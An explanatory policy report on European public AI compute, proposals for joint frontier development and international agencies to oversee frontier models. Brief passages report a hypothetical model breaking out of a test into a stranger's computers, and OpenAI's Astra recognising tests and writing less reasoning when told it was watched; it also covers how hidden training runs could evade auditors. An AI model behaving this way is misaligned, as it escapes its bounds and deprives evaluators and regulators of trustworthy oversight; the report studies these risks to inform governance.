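The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through a partnership called EuroHPC, which also oversees 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller "antennas". The factories and antennas give free support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The network's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 H100 chips.

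The planned gigafactories are much larger. EuroHPC owns supercomputers outright, whereas industry-led consortia will build and run the gigafactories and sell computing time to public authorities. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes. The totals in the last column add up the minimum or maximum for each site.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
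| Minimum H100-equivalents at the start | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| EU money at the start | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each | Up to €4 billion |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW each | 150 MW each | 930 MW |

Member states must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not agreed on.

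The tender sets the minimum for each large site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, not 100,000 of the latest chips, as some reports say. A consortium that bought chips two and a half times as fast as an H100 would need only 40,000.

The public will control much less of this computing than the headline figures imply. In the first phase, the EU and member states will pay €2 billion over five years. At €2 per hour for an H100, that would buy a billion hours, enough to run about 22,800 chips continuously for the five years. That is about a tenth of the 220,000 chips at the seven sites, and slightly fewer than JUPITER has. A 50% volume discount would double the share, but the authorities are also buying software and support, which cost extra.

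A public research team that wanted to train a very large model would need most of a site at once. The site's operator has to provide that many chips only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. A whole site of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of its rated speed could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. A run ten times as large would take most of a year.

#### Who may use them

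An EU-controlled company must coordinate each project, and both the site and its operating data must stay in the EU. Consortia also have to plan for a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening. A public governance body must approve foreign users whose access raises security concerns.

But the rules also let American cloud companies rent capacity as "anchor customers", the large buyers that make a project viable, and run it independently. The services they sell from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, although user screening still applies. A gigafactory could therefore give Microsoft or Amazon extra European capacity, with public money reducing the investors' risk. EuroHPC accepts this as a way to fill the sites early on and asks consortia for a plan to widen their customer base later, which is reasonable if the European customers do come.

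Some likely bidders told the news site Reporter that few companies want to rent computing to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They also complained that the public contribution, which EuroHPC caps at 34 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, doesn't cover buildings or electricity. They objected to a mandatory equal split between training models and running them, but they seem to have misread the tender. The split applies only to the time that public authorities buy at medium sites, and it is between development platforms and ready-made AI services.

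#### Progress so far

ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and that 77 groups expressed interest. The formal call opened only on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the deadline moved to 3 December after no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for projects this size seldom submit three weeks early, so the lack of bids was weak evidence of low interest. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that EuroHPC then gave the medium sites until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets. On 25 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December.

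ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called the first delay very regrettable but said that projects worth billions need several countries and companies to cooperate. Serious candidates include a Telefónica-led group that includes the Spanish government and Santander, and an alliance between Telia and Nokia, which plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

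The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to open, so the first phase could start as late as the second half of 2028.

### Next to one company

Even the full programme would provide less computing than OpenAI has now. If all seven sites reached their minimum size, their 600,000 H100-equivalents would be 34 percent of the 1,743,000 that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The first phase would be 13 percent. OpenAI will also have grown by then. Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to build 12 gigawatts of computing by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. The gigafactories' 930 megawatts would be about 8 percent of that.

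The funding gap is similar. Eurasia Review's *The AI Boom Can Raise Billions* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and could invest about 75 percent more in 2026. That would bring the 2026 total to roughly $700 billion, an average of $140 billion per company. At an assumed rate of one dollar per euro, the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed equals less than three days of spending by an average company in this group. The full €30 billion in public and private money equals about 11 weeks.

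Most European users need far less computing power than OpenAI. A hospital that wants to adapt an open-weight model to its own records may need a few dozen chips for a week, and an AI gigafactory could serve thousands of such customers. The gigafactory programme therefore looks much better suited to widening access to computing than to catching up with frontier developers.

### The Global Fund and regional pools

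Developing countries have far less computing power than Europe. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He noted that this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. An earlier UN report on voluntary financing set the goal of a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*).

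If the fund raised the full amount, spent it all on computing and divided it equally among the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, each would get about $22 million. That would rent about 1,300 H100s for one year at $2 an hour each. This is enough to adapt existing models to local languages and run them for public services, but the countries would still rely on foreign developers for the models themselves.

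Countries can get more computing power for their money by sharing chips. If ten countries each need 1,000 chips for five weeks a year, one set of 1,000 can serve them all if they take turns. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund the pools together. The proposal has no published budget, size or location, and it leaves open who would decide the order in which countries use the chips. A cloud company that donated chips might also expect a say in which software runs on them.

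### Models that the public pays for

If a government provides only computing time, the recipients choose the project. If it also pays for the model, it can ask for support for languages that commercial developers neglect, and require documented training data and an open-weight release.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the JUPITER supercomputer could in principle supply in about eight days if it did nothing else. Money and chips are therefore no obstacle to a respectable public model. Such a model will lag well behind the best commercial ones, but no foreign company or government can switch it off.

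Deciding whether to release a public model openly becomes harder as these models improve, because nobody can undo the release. Public funding does not make a model safer if it could be used to break into hospital computer systems.

### The Oxford blueprint

A joint developer would try to catch up with the frontier itself. The most detailed recent plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, and published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It argues that mid-sized economies must otherwise either adopt American or Chinese models, which a foreign government can restrict, or avoid them and see their companies and armies fall behind. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026, seven months after the paper, strengthens the argument about foreign restrictions.

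The plan is meant for "AI bridge powers", countries that have significant talent and computing power but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. It names no founding members. Some countries could join fully and others only as research partners.

**Cost.** The blueprint gives no total budget, but it projects the cost of the world's leading training run from about $480 million in 2025, growing 2.4-fold a year:

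$$K_t = 0.48 \times 2.4^{\,t-2025} \text{ billion dollars}$$

A single training run would cost $1.2 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A full programme would cost more, because some runs fail and developers need several a year. The hardware for a leading cluster would cost about $21 billion by 2028.

Members would combine their supercomputers and the EU's gigafactories, and rent as little as possible from foreign owners. In October 2025, the six G7 countries other than the United States had clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips in Epoch AI's data, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The data cover only clusters that Epoch AI could identify, so the ratio of roughly 1 to 14 is more informative than the totals.

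Researchers would work together at a few core sites, fewer than one per member. Member states would oversee appointed managers, who could act quickly. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people and receive rights to the models in return. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

That omission matters because release and access are two of the decisions the project is supposed to take back from companies. Speed and shared control also conflict. If ten members each had a veto and an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a release, at least one would object about 40 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Majority voting avoids the deadlock but lets the project release a model that some of its owners consider dangerous.

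#### Is it feasible?

Abecassis and colleagues claim that a partnership can reach the frontier without matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close with less money, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work outside the United States and China or originally come from other countries. DeepSeek's and Mistral's results are good evidence that a cheaper project can follow the leaders fairly closely, but according to the blueprint itself, both remained below the frontier. The 87 also include people who built their careers in California and would not necessarily move because of their nationality.

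The EU's gigafactory plans have fallen behind the blueprint's forecast of five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The current tender requires 220,000 H100-equivalents across seven sites, probably in 2028, and most of that capacity will go to commercial customers. One leading training run in 2028 is projected to cost $6.6 billion, which exceeds the maximum the EU plans to spend on all seven gigafactories.

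The project is still possible, since the countries involved could afford tens of billions if they treated AI like defence. But the blueprint shows only that they have enough resources between them, and the gigafactory tender suggests that committing those resources is harder.

### CERN, Airbus or a single project

Campaigners for a "CERN for AI" want a publicly funded laboratory with shared equipment, modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. Holger Hoos, who co-wrote the blueprint, has long promoted the idea through a European research network. Von der Leyen made the same comparison when she announced the gigafactories, although these are commercial data centres with a public customer.

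The blueprint resembles CERN less than its supporters suggest. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The blueprint's partnership would protect trade secrets, probably license its models and strengthen its members' military capabilities. In those respects it is closer to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments supported so that airlines would not depend on Boeing.

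Some proposals go further and would allow only one project in the world to develop the most advanced AI. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that a Multinational AGI Consortium do this work and that governments ban everyone else from it.

| | CERN-type laboratory | Oxford blueprint | One exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Published research and shared equipment | Frontier models for members | The only frontier models |
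| Other developers | Continue | Continue | Must stop at a set limit |
| States it needs | Any willing group | Several mid-sized economies | The United States and China as well |
| Effect on the race between developers | Little | One more competitor | Ends it, if everyone complies |

### The December pledge

European companies have begun arranging some joint development while governments discuss it. On 3 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens would work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Mistral and ASML plan to build computing capacity for advanced models. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens will create chip design centres, and Mistral, BMW and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles.

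The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030 to 2035. This political estimate has no published method and deserves little weight. The €3 billion that 80 companies attached to about 30 further projects is a more concrete figure.

The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy shares in companies that work on AI, semiconductors or space connectivity. Shares can carry votes, so the fund could in principle give the public a say in what a developer trains and releases, which grants and purchases of computing time normally don't. But a small stake without a board seat would bring very little influence.

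On present evidence, the pledge is more likely to create a regional champion than to spread control. Of the eight, only Mistral develops leading general-purpose models, and it is involved in several of the projects. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. European customers would gain a stronger supplier under European law, as airlines did with Airbus, but Mistral's managers would make the kinds of decisions that OpenAI's managers make now.

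An EU stake in Mistral would also give the Commission a conflict of interest, because its AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act against Mistral. Officials might hesitate to fine the company or order a model withdrawn if that would lose money for an EU fund. Appointing independent managers for the fund would reduce the problem, as would barring the AI Office from seeing the fund's holdings.

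### American chips and slow tenders

Critics say that a European data centre full of Nvidia chips only moves the dependence from models to hardware. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that, after a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues concede that getting enough computing power currently requires American chips.

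Dependence on foreign chips is arguably a less immediate risk than dependence on closed models. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, whereas a European owner could keep running chips it had already installed. An export ban would hurt when the owner needed spare parts, software updates or a replacement a few years later. Europe's ability to retaliate by withholding ASML's machines makes a cut-off less likely, but it does not help a laboratory that needs 100,000 new chips this year.

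The more damaging objection is that public projects are slow. If the first gigafactories open in late 2028, they will do so more than three and a half years after the announcement. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months. Public machines can also be delayed. The blueprint gave 2026 as the expected date for Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, but it is now due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

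EuroHPC's tender sets a level of performance and rewards consortia for using the newest hardware. This avoids the worst effect of delay, which would be ordering chips that are obsolete on delivery. Private builders also wait years for grid connections in many places. But a joint developer would need to make decisions of this size every year. Splitting sites among countries to win their votes would slow it further and scatter the chips that a large training run needs together.

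### Would one joint project concentrate power?

A jointly owned project's effect on concentration depends on whether others may compete with it. Measured by computing capacity, the five American developers had a concentration index of 2,219 at the end of 2025. If a sixth developer somehow controlled all 600,000 H100-equivalents of the finished gigafactories, the index would fall to about 1,920. This estimate favors the partnership, because the American companies will keep growing, but the change is toward less concentration. If the project were the only developer allowed, the index would be 10,000, the maximum.

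A sixth competitor might push the others to release models sooner, and governments that want military advantages may be no more patient than investors. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so force companies to be more careful. Anthropic's founders made a similar argument for competing at the frontier, but the company has since dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

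An exclusive project would have no rivals, so it could stop a dangerous training run without losing ground to a competitor. The lack of rivals would also be dangerous, because nobody outside the project could build a comparable model to check its claims, and users it refused would have no alternative. Whoever gained control of its management, whether a powerful member state or a small group of staff, would hold more power than any company has today.

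Defenders answer that many governments would share that control. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that in their own, non-exclusive partnership, members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. Designers could also assign training, safety approval and access to separate bodies, so that no single vote decides all three. These safeguards would help against a takeover by one member, but much less if the members agreed to exclude the rest of the world.

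An exclusive project would also first need an agreement that hardly any government has accepted. The United States and China would have to close or hand over their leading laboratories, and each would want inspectors to confirm that the other had done so.

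## Proposals for an international agency over frontier models

A single exclusive project would need inspectors, and so would any milder agreement that let companies keep frontier models but limited how they build them. The Call for Control, which leaders signed in September 2026, asked UN members to explore an institution for such inspections. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres also wanted the institution to convene states whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. Researchers have described in more detail how such a body might exercise authority over a company.

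### Inspectors, standards or chips

One proposal is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to bombs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national laws that require developers to announce large training runs, protect them against theft and share test results, and require data-centre owners to report large computing jobs. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national regimes and monitor them, eventually by inspecting data centres. Its power over developers would be indirect, because each developer's government would have to pass the laws and admit the inspectors.

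Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford institute that published the blueprint for joint development, proposed a standards body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. Member states would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws, and the body would certify which countries meet them. It would not send inspectors to companies. The standards could ban models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to build its successors only under strict supervision. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines from a country that failed to qualify, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Members could also refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated places.

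Belfield would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civil nuclear technology. Only countries with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips, so developers in other countries could not buy them. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, random audits would check who holds it, and later chips might have built-in monitoring features. Governments could also refuse a large stock of chips to a domestic company that broke the rules.

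| | Inspection agency | Standards body | Chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the international body examines | National regulators and, later, data centres | National laws, and data from developers and hosts | Where chips are and who holds them |
| Who can give the company an order | Its national regulator | Its national regulator | Its national regulator, or an exporting country that refuses a licence |
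| What a failing country risks | A bad report and the loss of its certificate | Loss of trade in AI products, chips and cloud services | No new advanced chips |
| Whose cooperation it cannot do without | Countries where developers train | Several large trading partners | Countries that design and make chips |

Trager's body would be the quickest to create. He thinks a summit declaration could set it up within months, but that a treaty may never pass. Jeremie Harris, whose firm advises the US government on AI risk, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it (Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*).

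In all three designs, only governments can give orders to companies, so none of these bodies would be supranational in the way the EU is.

### One training run from registration to sanction

Suppose a developer in California plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and rents 200,000 H100-equivalents in Texas. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, the run would take about 72 days. Suppose also that the United States has joined an inspection agency and passed the laws that Belfield describes.

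1. Registration. The developer tells the US regulator how large the run will be and where it will take place. The host separately reports that a customer has booked 200,000 chips, and the regulator sends a summary to the international agency. The two companies hold all the information, but each can expose a lie by the other. This check disappears when one company is both developer and host, as Google is. Nobody has to approve anything at this point.
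2. Threshold. The regulator compares the plan with a legal limit, here 10^26 FLOP. Only the developer knows the model's size and the amount of training data, but the regulator can work out from the booking what the chips could deliver. If the developer claims that the run is exempt, the regulator can reject the claim.
3. Evaluation. The developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, of the kind that nuclear plants need. Evaluators can test the previous model and inspect the security arrangements. They cannot test the new model, because it does not exist yet, so they depend on the developer's forecasts. They can report that the case is weak, but the regulator decides.
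4. Permission. The regulator decides whether training may start, and decides again before release, once evaluators have tested the finished model. The international agency receives the decisions and can object to the US government that they fall below the agreed standard. It cannot overrule them.
5. Monitoring. The host knows how many chips are running, and auditors see anonymised usage reports. Only the developer sees what the model is learning, unless evaluators work inside the company. The regulator can order a halt, and the host can enforce it by switching off the machines.
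6. Incident report. On day 50 the model breaks out of a test and into a stranger's computers. The victim may notice before the developer does. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for American law would give a company 15 days to report a serious security incident (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*), which is a fifth of this whole run. Once the regulator knows, it can suspend permission, and the agency can warn other countries.
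7. Sanction. If the developer hid the incident, the regulator can fine it or refuse the release. If the regulator does nothing, the agency's members can criticise the United States or, under a chip agreement, stop supplying it.

The threat in the last step is weak against the United States. American companies already own most of the world's AI compute and design most of its AI chips, so a ban on imports would hurt them slowly. Taiwan could do real damage by refusing to make their chips, but it depends on American protection.

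Kenya's government would still benefit from the agency. Before a model reached its citizens, it would learn that the training run existed and which tests the model had passed. At present it usually learns both from a company's launch announcement.

### What outsiders can check

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) says that the process of developing and deploying a frontier model can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Focusing on the process is sensible because an auditor can establish what a company did much more reliably than what its model will do.

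| What is checked | By whom | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a country has passed the agreed laws | The international body, from public texts | Yes |
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Foreign governments, from satellite images and power supplies | Yes |
| How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Auditors with access to the host's logs | Yes, if the law or a contract gives them access |
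| Whether the company ran the tests it promised | Evaluators inside the company | Yes, if they have enough access |
| Whether chips were training a model or answering customers | Auditors, from detailed records or special hardware | Only partly |
| Whether another country is secretly training a model | Foreign inspectors | Not reliably |
| Whether a finished model is safe | Evaluators | No |

Compute is the easiest thing to monitor because a big run needs so much of it. The time $t$ that a run takes is

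$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r\,u}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $n$ the number of chips, $r$ their rated speed and $u$ the share of that speed they achieve. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s about a month, would take 10,000 of them more than nine months and 1,000 of them eight years. A small group with a hidden room of chips cannot reach the frontier this way. Researchers writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* make the same point. They think one computer training a small model may be undetectable, but that going well beyond today's models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

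A company that already has a huge declared fleet could hide a run more easily. The run that takes 100,000 chips a month would occupy under 6 percent of the chips that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025. An inspector who counted buildings would see nothing unusual. To find the run, auditors would have to sample what individual chips are doing. If a share $f$ of the chips works on an undeclared run and an auditor checks $m$ chips at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

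$$P = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

With $f$ at 5.7 percent, 50 checks have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation at least once. But one method Belfield describes, sending a chip a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply, shows only that the chip is busy. The company can say it was answering customers' questions, so the auditor also needs a trustworthy record of what the chip was doing.

Engineers are developing hardware that could supply such a record without exposing how a company trains its models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up this work so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. In the hardest case for such hardware, Harris says no existing technology would let the United States confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

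Better inspection can also expose more secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies the case to AI and argues that the problems of detecting violations and protecting secrets make each other worse. For instance, better AI tools help an inspector detect a hidden training run, but also infer secrets from the same logs.

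The bottom row of the table is the most troubling for any agency that licenses releases. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Evaluators can therefore confirm that a company ran a test properly and still not know what the result means.

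The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy. He also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

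### Nuclear plants, airliners and banks

Each of these designs borrows from an industry that states already regulate across borders. The comparisons help, though each fails in a different place.

Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), rejects the nuclear comparison because states built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities and tested them in ways others could detect, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Private ownership is less of an obstacle than she suggests, since IAEA inspectors visit privately owned power plants with the agreement of the owners' governments. Belfield adds that AI's supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

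The comparison with the IAEA fails because AI is harder to account for than nuclear material. Plutonium can be weighed, and the amount needed for a bomb has barely changed in decades. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and a thief can copy a finished model without anything going missing. The IAEA also does less than its admirers want from an AI agency, since national regulators license reactors. And the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises decide which of their plants to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have the most difficulty with the equivalent countries, the United States and China.

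An international agency may have inspectors and relevant expertise but no authority over AI companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and inspects chemical plants under a treaty. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that it has no power to make an AI developer show whether a model helps people make nerve gas.

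Amodei prefers aviation as a precedent. Manufacturers cannot sell an airliner until a national authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, has certified the design. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets worldwide standards and audits governments, and countries largely accept one another's certificates. This system suits a private industry well, but certifying a new type of aircraft takes years, and a frontier model may have a successor within months.

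Aviation certification can also fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and other countries relied on the American certificate. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China then grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, so mutual recognition need not take away an importing country's right to refuse. AI evaluators have a further problem, because a model, unlike an aircraft, may be able to detect that it is being tested.

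Trager's main model is the finance sector's Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which G7 leaders created with a short paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration. It sets rules against money laundering and reviews whether governments enforce them. Banks treat customers from countries it blacklists as a serious risk and often leave those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It adopted new rules within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

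FATF is the closest fit of the three because it deals with private firms through their governments. But its power depends on nearly every bank needing access to dollars, and countries outside the United States and China have no equivalent leverage over frontier developers. FATF has also been more lenient with powerful countries. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never blacklisted the country.

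FATF writes rules quickly but reviews each country only once every several years, and a developer might go through many generations of models in that time. Trager responds that outsiders can check whether a country has adopted the standards by reading its laws. But this doesn't show whether the country enforces them. For example, the Biden administration's controls on model parameters were law, but nobody enforced them.

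### Whether licences protect the leaders

A licensing agency could keep new companies out of frontier development, even if compliance costs are small. An established company can support its safety case with results from earlier models, which a newcomer lacks. If the agency takes six months over each application, a newcomer may run out of money while a company with products on sale keeps earning.

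Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, objects to licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks the risks are too varied for one licensing body to understand, and that AI companies and their opponents would both put political pressure on it. He would rather let private organisations verify safety claims. That avoids a single gatekeeper, but verifiers competing for customers would have a reason to be lenient.

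The American review process gives his worry some support. An executive order of June 2026 asked for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and the White House has decided to keep that framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts this with old export controls on encryption, for which the government published the thresholds and classified only the assessment methods. Companies that cannot read the criteria have to rely on their contacts, which gives large developers an advantage because they have more.

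The chip agreement could entrench the leading developers most firmly. It would let American companies keep the chips they have and make it harder for a country without a certificate to start developing frontier models. The Mint version goes further and would stop production of chips that can train such models. That would hold back the leading developers too, but no new ones could join them for as long as it worked.

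Requiring a licence for release would probably disadvantage open-weight models. Nobody can recall one after an accident, so a careful official would ask for much stronger evidence of safety than for a closed model. This is defensible for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but applying the same standard to every frontier model would remove the main alternative for users whom a closed developer refuses or Washington cuts off. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that American officials are already considering restrictions on open models, and that such measures are often partly reversed but usually leave some restrictions in place.

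The case for licensing is clearest when a company decides whether to release a model. According to Rodriguez, Astra's testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under licensing, an agency would have made that decision instead of OpenAI, and the outcome would have depended on who bore the burden of proof. The testers' uncertainty would have stopped the release if OpenAI had to show that Astra was safe, but not if the agency had to show that it was dangerous.

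A common rule would also remove one reason for companies to lower their own standards. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That condition would not be met if the law also stopped competitors from releasing such systems.

### Thresholds, money, votes and jobs

Belfield would raise the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a few of the largest runs. Anthropic, by contrast, expects in its June framework that dangerous models will need less and less compute, so it would review the criteria every year and eventually replace compute with capability tests. An agency could use both measures, requiring developers to report above a compute limit and to get permission above a capability limit. It would have to write the capability limit itself, since the companies' own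 thresholds share no benchmark, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes.

Anthropic's version applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. This protects small challengers better than the EU's rule, which applies regardless of the developer's size, but it also exempts a small, well-equipped laboratory with a dangerous model. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) likewise favours rules based on the company, because thresholds for individual models go out of date.

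An agency funded by the companies it supervises can become dependent on them. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Industry funding does not create this dependence if the law fixes the amount and nobody can withhold it. A levy of 0.1 percent on the roughly $700 billion that five technology companies may invest in 2026 would raise $700 million. Voluntary contributions would let the largest contributor threaten to leave. State funding would carry the same risk if one government paid most of it.

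Giving seats to countries without frontier developers would give their interests more weight in an agency's decisions. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) argues that most African countries use frontier models but do not make them, and may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks. These countries have no developer of their own to protect, but they may have few people able to judge a safety case, and a developer could try to win their votes with cheap access. The IAEA reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and its members elect the rest by region. An AI agency could do the same, and let the whole board set standards while a small technical staff handles companies' secrets.

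Few people outside the companies have tested frontier models, so an agency that refused to hire any former company employees would lack expertise. It could instead bar recruits from decisions about their former employer for two years, require them to sell their shares in it, and pay them for a year after they leave the agency so that they don't have to go straight to a developer. Requiring them to sell their shares matters more since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, because employees may now hold stock whose price moves with a regulator's decision.

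### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed on 30 November

Two leading AI developers asked for limits on their own industry on the same day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published five principles for legislation, summarized most fully in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should advance only in approved stages.

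| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | Before a company trains, uses internally or releases a frontier model | When a model is about to pass a capability threshold |
| What the company must do | Assess risks, accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, meet standards that rise with capability | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards |
| Who decides | A public authority, under a clear procedure | Not stated; the standards are shared between laboratories |
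| Extra brake | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor | Limits on how far AI may exceed people, which can rise over time |
| What follows a breach | The authority can block training, internal use or release | Not stated |

Anthropic also announced measures of its own. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable.

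Amodei wants the United States to legislate first, setting minimum requirements that individual states may exceed. In September he listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, after placing evaluators inside companies and setting common standards among democracies (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for international oversight with inspections and possible limits on deployment, according to Business Standard. Their new text mentions common standards but gives governments no particular role. In June OpenAI wanted the American testing centre to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block models, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

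OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

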